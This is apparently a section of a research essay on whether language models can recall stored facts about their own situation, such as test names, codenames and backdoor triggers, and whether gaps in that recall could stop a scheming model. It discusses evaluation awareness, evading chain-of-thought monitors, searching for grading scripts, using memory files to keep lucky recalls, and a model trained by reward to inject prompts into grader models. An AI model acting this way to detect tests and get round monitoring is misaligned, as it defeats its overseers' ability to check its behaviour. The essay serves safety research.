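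Reversal is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop to 9 percent. The models had to get from an alias to the chatbot's name, and most of the sample documents put the two in that order, as in "Latent released Pangolin". One puts the company after the name, so across 200 varied documents per chatbot, the models probably saw both orders often. A better explanation is that the models had to do two look-ups without writing down the name in between, which Balesni and colleagues later found to be very hard with fine-tuned facts. Newer models can follow several links without writing out the steps when the facts are familiar, so the 9 percent result is weak evidence about them.

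Prompt format also mattered a great deal. With one of the other formats, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time when the prompt gave only an alias. With the standard format, the largest of these models never answered in German when the prompt gave Pangolin's name.

### How much of this was unwritten?

Berglund and colleagues wanted to know what models could do without a chain of thought, so they checked ten replies per task for written reasoning and found none. They also tried a format in which the model first writes a thought, for example that it is a German-speaking model and must respond in German. The largest GPT-3 scored 42 percent this way, compared with 37 percent in the standard format, but across all their tests the researchers found no significant advantage for formats that encourage reasoning.

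Another researcher, who extended the experiment with a newer version of GPT-3, thought this check was too lenient. Many replies named the task before answering, for example by saying that the calling code for Australia is 61. Writing "calling code" first is a small amount of verbalized recall. When only the bare answer was accepted, accuracy fell from 34 to 17 percent.

Most of that loss was due to format. After the researcher put a few examples of bare answers in the prompt, the strict score returned to about its earlier level. So GPT-3 could often do the task without writing its name first, but by default it wrote the name when it could.

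The same follow-up tested more extravagant paraphrases, with GPT-4 rewriting the descriptions as poems and reports. These raised accuracy by about 70 percentage points on calling codes and from zero to 20 percent on German, but some other tasks didn't improve at all. Adding still more paraphrases didn't help further. Changing only the prompt format made the overall score vary from 32 to 50 percent. The model made real progress on two of six new, less familiar tasks, and those two were probably the easiest. Because the results vary so much with wording, I would treat any single percentage from these experiments as a rough guide.

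### When a reward does the rest

In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues let a model profit from what it had stored. They took Llama-1 models with 7 billion parameters that had trained on the chatbot descriptions, asked how Pangolin would review various films, and trained the models by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = s + 10 × G

where *s* is a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the review is, and *G* is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The requests were in English and didn't mention German, so a model was very unlikely to discover the larger reward by accident.

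Models trained on the descriptions of Pangolin quickly learned to answer in German. After 500 training steps they did so 88 percent of the time, and their average reward was 9.16. Otherwise identical models trained without the descriptions wrote increasingly cheerful English reviews, and their average reward never exceeded about 0.95. In the earlier test, a model of this size had answered as Pangolin in German only about 9 percent of the time, but reinforcement learning could build on those rare successes, as it probably did when Shen and colleagues' models learned to name their triggers. Here, though, the prompt supplied the name "Pangolin", so the models used only the link from name to behaviour.

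### Knowing which model the documents are about

Pangolin's name was in the prompt, but a real model also has to recognise that what it has stored applies to itself. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage it is in, and applies this knowledge to itself. Formally, a model knows a fact if it answers "Yes" however it is asked whether the fact is true. This tests recognition, because the question contains the fact. The condition that the model applies its knowledge to itself is stricter, because the model must give whichever answer its knowledge implies would be best for it. A model could meet the first condition and fail the last simply because nothing in its context prompted it to recall the fact.

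Ordinary training on web text might teach a model to recognize that a document describes its own situation, since information about how its training data was produced could help it predict that data. Berglund and colleagues imagine a developer who deletes any document that shares 2,000 tokens in a row with an earlier one. If a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, its next token must differ from the earlier document's, and a model trained on a description of the deletion rule could predict this. They acknowledge that a model might learn the pattern from examples first, in which case the description would not help. Later training on conversations is a more direct route because it rewards a model for accurate statements about itself.

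A model also needs to distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones, because statements online about AI systems are often outdated or wrong. In another of the chatbot experiments, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training data also showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right three times out of four, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description for 92 percent of the remaining chatbots. The experiment tested only whether GPT-3 could state the descriptions, not act on them.

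Laine and colleagues moved from invented chatbots to real models in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the dataset has more than 13,000 questions and instructions in seven categories. The survey describes the ability being tested as knowing one's identity and facts about oneself, drawing inferences about one's situation, and acting on them. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) notes that some of the questions are tailored to specific models. The right answer to a question about a model's developer, for example, depends on the model.

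Direct questions of this kind contain a cue. A model that correctly answers who developed it can recall that fact when prompted, and developers can train it on exactly that question. But it might still fail to recall the fact in the middle of a coding task. Training a model on many synthetic documents that researchers write about its supposed circumstances has a similar limitation. The chatbot experiments show that this training can work when hundreds of varied documents state each fact, but a real safety test may be described in only a few papers.

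### From a test's features to its name

In every chatbot experiment, the prompt contained a name or an alias that also appeared in the documents. Berglund and colleagues describe a harder case that they didn't test, in which a model has to label an example from a dataset using a paper it trained on that discusses the dataset but includes no examples. A model in a safety test often faces the same problem.

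A document about a test usually names the test before describing it, whereas a model taking the test sees the details first. In a well-known scenario from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, a model trades shares for a firm and receives an inside tip. A typical account mentions Apollo's insider-trading test before describing the firm and the tip. If all the model's training text followed that order, experiments on the reversal curse suggest that seeing the details would not help it recall the name.

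There are several ways around this. Some documents will describe the scenario before naming it. Others may print the test's prompt and then explain how the testers scored the replies, which teaches the link from prompt to scoring. For a model trying to pass, the scoring is more useful than the name. A model that reasons in writing can also guess and check, by listing published tests and recalling what happens in each. The list is short because few tests are famous, but the model must first think to look for a test.

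A model can take that first step without having trained on any document about the particular test. Fiction, puzzles, exam questions and discussions of AI contain contrived situations, and a model can learn from them what an artificial set-up looks like. A file of incriminating emails that happens to be open, or a password left exactly where the model will look, can then cue the general idea of a test. This is recall only in a weak sense, since the model is applying a broad pattern to the current situation.

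### What evaluation awareness is evidence of

Models now often remark that they may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, and that its system card, the technical report published with it, described far greater situational awareness than before. The remark in the headline doesn't name a test or a paper. We would expect such a remark from a model that has noticed something odd about the conversation, though a model could also recall a paper without mentioning it.

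Changing a conversation changes how much it looks like a test to the model. One group of testers built a more realistic version of an automated safety audit, and 74 percent of the time Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the new version less test-like than those from the original. The model's weights, and therefore the documents stored in them, were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the transcripts.

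Such suspicions appear more often in the outputs of OpenAI's recent models. The AI news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought showed much more evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the trade site Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 percent of samples when Astra used high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. According to that summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

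Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations. An increase in signs of awareness doesn't establish that they always will be. A low rate of written remarks also wouldn't show that a model had failed to notice a test, because a model that does more of its reasoning without writing may recognise tests silently, and it is hard to tell how often this happens.

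These rates also combine several kinds of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for chain-of-thought reasoning about matters such as how the model will be graded or rewarded. A model can reason this way because the prompt looks like a benchmark, or because its training rewarded attention to grading, without recalling any document about the test. In one honeypot test, OpenAI hid a second, illegitimate way to solve a hacking problem. Astra never tried to use it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried most of the time. But Astra reasoned about its grading in about half of the runs, so its restraint may have been partly a response to being tested.

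Timing can separate recall from inference more cleanly. If testers build a test after a model's training has ended, the model can't have stored any document about it, so any suspicion it shows must come from the prompt or from documents about similar tests. OpenAI distinguished such tests from others in a clarification it added to the GPT-6 Astra system card a few days after publication. With older, published scenarios, either explanation is possible, and good behaviour doesn't show which is right. For example, Claude models refrain from insider trading in Apollo's scenario, but this might be because they recall the paper, because the set-up looks contrived, or because they would not trade on inside information anyway.

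A high rate of suspicion is also different from an ability to tell tests from real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 41.1 percent of tests and, to pick a figure for illustration, in 5 percent of real conversations. If one conversation in a hundred is a test, then only

(0.01 × 0.411) / (0.01 × 0.411 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 8 percent

of its suspicions are correct. For a scheming model, however, false alarms may cost little, because it would merely behave well in some real conversations too. Missed tests are the greater danger to it, and a model that acted only on the suspicions in this example would miss 59 percent of them. Recalling a document about the specific test could reduce both kinds of error, since the model could compare the details instead of relying on a general impression.

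Developers can respond by removing the cues. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of real internal use alongside fixed tests. If a simulation closely matched ordinary use, a model might have stored a full description of the method and still have nothing in its context to suggest that the description applied.

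## Which facts about its situation could a model never surface by reasoning?

Strictly speaking, a language model could surface any fact about its situation. It gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any name, codename or trigger phrase. (Many programs that run models discard the least likely tokens at each step, which rules out some strings.) GPT-3 would probably have produced the right names in *The Reversal Curse* after tens of thousands of attempts, but it would have produced the other invented names about as often and had no way to tell which was right.

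A useful definition of "never" therefore has to specify how long the model may reason and what it must do with the fact after writing it.

### Effectively unreachable

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues describe some right answers as "effectively unreachable" without reasoning, though the same models produced them when they reasoned. So whether a fact is unreachable depends on the context and the budget.

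To make this precise, let R be the probability that a model, starting from a given context and reasoning for at most a given number of tokens, writes the fact and then relies on it. The fact is effectively unreachable if

R(model that trained on the fact) − R(identical model that did not) < ε

where ε is the smallest difference that matters for the purpose. The comparison removes lucky guesses. A model that treats every conversation as a test will be right about every test, whether or not it has stored anything about them. For a name or phrase that could be almost anything, the second term is close to zero and only the first matters.

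Writing a fact among many wrong guesses achieves little unless the model then relies on it. In *Inside-Out*, even the probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained often failed to pick out the right answer when it was among a model's 1,000 attempts. When Sok and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B try different first characters, at least one attempt was right for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually preferred its own wrong start. They conclude that choosing between starts will need evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document.

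### How much do repeated failures prove?

Suppose a model fails to produce a fact in *n* independent attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95 percent confidence. For large *n* it is close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. It also warns that finding no harmful events does not show that a treatment never causes them.

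After 200 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or 150 successes in 10,000 conversations. The 1,000 failures in *Inside-Out* lower that upper limit to 0.3 percent for each question. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failures.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose 1 percent of prompts contain a good cue for a fact, and a model always recalls the fact from those prompts and never from the rest. A tester who tries 200 random prompts has a 13 percent chance of missing all the good ones. If the tester instead repeats one bad prompt 200 times, every attempt will fail, and the failures won't show whether other prompts would work.

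The rule also assumes that the tester notices every success. A model may use a fact without writing it down, or may deliberately leave it out of its answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models without written reasoning mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it. Zero mentions in 200 attempts therefore limit the estimate of how often a model discloses a fact, but the model might use the fact more often than that.

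### A test for stored facts

Sampling can't explain why a fact fails to appear or predict which change to the prompt would bring it out. The test below is meant to do both. It is an original proposal based on the experiments on recall, and nobody has validated it.

It applies only to facts that the model has encoded, which a tester can establish with the method of Calderon and colleagues. An encoded fact is out of reach from a given context, within a given budget, if all of these conditions hold:

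- No cue in the context leads to the fact.
- No chain of forward recalls that starts from the context leads to such a cue.
- The model can't find the fact by guessing, because there are too many candidates or because it can't check them.
- The context contains no evidence from which the model could infer the fact.

Each condition is a matter of degree, because a cue may work once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. A cue may also work only after the model has written something, since even meaningless filler brings out some answers, so a tester should not judge a cue only by the model's immediate answers.

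No cue can make a model recall a fact it never encoded, such as the details of a test built after training ended or a monitoring rule that the developer never published. The model may still infer such a fact. In the 2023 talk, Evans gave the example of a future GPT-6. Its developers might remove everything about their planned tests from its training data, and the model might guess the missing information from the rest. Thinking rarely helped with Wikipedia facts that models had not encoded, but situational facts may be easier to infer because the conversation is evidence about them.

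### Five facts about a model's situation

The table applies the test to a model that reasons in writing but has no search engine or files. The verdicts are judgments, not measurements, and are based on experiments with other kinds of facts.

| Fact | Best route to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and developer | Asking itself the question | Reachable |
| The name of a well-known test suite | Listing suites and recalling what each contains | Reachable, if the model thinks to look |
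| A codename that always comes before the public name | Guessing, if the codenames follow a pattern | Usually out of reach |
| A rare trigger string | None | Out of reach |
| A detail stated once, in one wording | Reciting the source | Usually out of reach, if encoded at all |

**Name and developer.** Developers can train a model to answer "Who made you?", and the model can generate that question in its reasoning and recall the answer even in the middle of a coding task, without any information from the context. Berglund and colleagues suggest in *Taken out of context* that models might learn the answer even without such training. As models grow, they form more detailed representations of earlier models, the companies that built them and the hardware they run on. These representations could plausibly come to include the model's own type and creator. The main fact a model could not recall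 this way is a name the developer chose after training ended, which the model can get only from its prompt.

If training documents name a test suite before describing it, a model may not be able to recall the name from the features in its prompt, but it can list the suites it knows and check each one. Listing and checking forty suites at 30 tokens each would take 1,200 tokens. If the prompt showed only one feature, and a tenth of all suites shared it, about four wrong suites would match. With three such features, each occurring independently, each wrong suite would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, so the model could trust a match. This method could still miss an obscure suite, because the model might never list it.

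The model also has to suspect a test before it starts listing them, and the evidence suggests that it can do so from the conversation alone. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model, where guessing would give 0.5. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that typical giveaways include terms used only in evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. It also cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test. But Li and colleagues asked the models whether each transcript was a test, and that question is itself a cue, so the scores don't measure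 how often a model would suspect a test without being asked.

Suppose a developer's documents always put a model's internal codename first, as in "Juniper was released as Model Seven", and the system prompt calls the model Model Seven. Other documents describe how the developer plans to monitor Juniper. If the model can't get from "Model Seven" to "Juniper", it can't use what it has stored about those plans. Almost any word could be a codename, so the model can't realistically guess it unless it knows, for example, that this developer names its models after trees. It could then go through fifty tree names and try to recall which model each was released as.

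Mentioning Juniper once in the prompt would remove the obstacle, and so would one document that gave the names in the opposite order. The training method matters too. Jeon and colleagues explain that in a masked diffusion model, training on the forward sentence also strengthens the link used to answer the reverse question. No published experiment seems to have tested codenames. The chatbot experiments with aliases come closest, but most of their documents gave the links in the useful order.

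**A rare trigger string.** A trigger is the clearest example of a fact that meets every condition in the test. The behaviour it sets off is a poor cue for recalling it, and an ordinary conversation contains neither a chain of cues leading to it nor any evidence about it. Guessing is impractical because there are about 60 million strings of five letters and digits, and writing them all out would take hundreds of millions of tokens. If the model happened to write its trigger, the string might set off the behaviour, which would be some evidence that the guess was right. But it might do nothing, because the model learned to respond to the string in a user's message and not in its own reasoning.

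Whether the model has encoded the trigger depends partly on what "encoded" means. The model has stored the link from the string to the behaviour, since it produces the behaviour whenever the string appears. But if it was trained to produce only the replies, it never practised writing the string. A trigger such as the arrival of a certain year may be easier to surface by reasoning, because a model can list the years and may find the date in its prompt.

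A model may be unable to recall a detail that its training data stated only once. For example, a paper's appendix might mention, in one sentence, that the testers read only a tenth of the transcripts, and the model might not encode this. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages, but it had probably seen most of them more than once, because many other sites copy Wikipedia. If the model did store the sentence, the best cue is probably the text just before it, so the model would have to recall the paper and recite it up to that point. Even at 90 percent accuracy per sentence, it would recite fifty sentences without an error only about once in 200 attempts.

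The chatbot experiments showed that rewording a sentence helps with this problem, but repeating it verbatim doesn't solve it. A model can therefore recall a detail much more easily when several papers discuss it in different words than when many websites copy it word for word.

### Could gaps in recall prevent scheming?

To behave well only when it matters, a scheming model might have to know that it is being tested, what the testers are measuring, whether anyone reads its reasoning, and how to tell when the test is over. Missing one of these facts could ruin its plan. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) reproduces an example from Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. It wrote both things in its reasoning, apparently without realising that the testers would read it. We can't tell from the example whether the model had stored this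 fact but failed to recall it, had never learned it, or had no wish to hide anything.

Evans comes closest to arguing that failures like these could make models safer, though the argument was about out-of-context reasoning in general, not reversed facts. If models are bad at such reasoning and don't improve with size, they can produce new knowledge and plans only by writing them out, where people or other models can stop them. Evans gave equal weight to the opposite case, that models could become good at it and form hidden plans, including ones to manipulate people. Newer models can follow several links without writing, which supports the second case for facts they recall easily, but this ability doesn't help when they can't recall a link in the direction they need.

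Models increasingly work with tools, which is the strongest reason to doubt that gaps in recall give much protection. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models under test search for files with names like "grader.py". A model that opens the grading script doesn't need to recall how the testers score it. A file path containing "juniper" would bring the codename into the context, and a web search could supply a reversed fact. Widely discussed facts also tend to appear in the training text in both orders, so the gaps mainly affect rare facts.

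A model with a memory file could also benefit from a single lucky recall. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per conversation of recalling a fact and recognising it as right. Without memory, its chance stays that small in every conversation. If it can save the fact, it has a 63 percent chance of having it after 1,000 conversations and a 95 percent chance after 3,000. But wrong guesses would also stay in the file, and a model that can't tell them from correct recalls would gain little. Nobody seems to have measured how often models recall situational facts by luck.

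Training can have the same effect without a memory file. Evans described an early experiment with a Llama model fine-tuned on statements that prompt injections earn high scores from language models that grade text. A prompt injection is text that tricks another model into obeying it. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to write film reviews and aim for a high score, it wrote a prompt injection 4 percent of the time. A model that hadn't trained on the statements never did. The injection earned a reward of 1,000, so reinforcement learning soon made it the usual response. The model never used it when the prompt said that a human would judge the review. The prompts gave the model a cue by describing the scoring, but the experiment still shows how quickly training can turn a rare use of stored facts into a habit.

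A model may not need any rare facts. If it behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test, a general suspicion that it is being tested is enough. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hobbhahn adds that covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when researchers remove this awareness and less common when they add it. Although neither result shows that the models were scheming, both show behaviour that depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested, which doesn't require it to recall a particular document.

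A model that suspects it is being tested can still misjudge what the test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognize an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the testers reward following them. A stored description of the scoring would help in this case, and failing to recall it could expose the model. Gaps in recall are therefore more likely to disrupt a plan that depends on the details of one test than a general policy of behaving well when observed.

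These recall failures can also make safety work harder. A cooperative model that can't recall its trigger can't warn anyone about it. A model may also fail to recall a fact in every test, then recall it after release when a user pastes in a paper or the model opens an old project file. The tests would then not have measured how the model behaves when it recalls the fact, which is the behaviour users would encounter. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving a model stored facts about its own monitoring, confirming that it can't recall them during a test, and then adding a cue.
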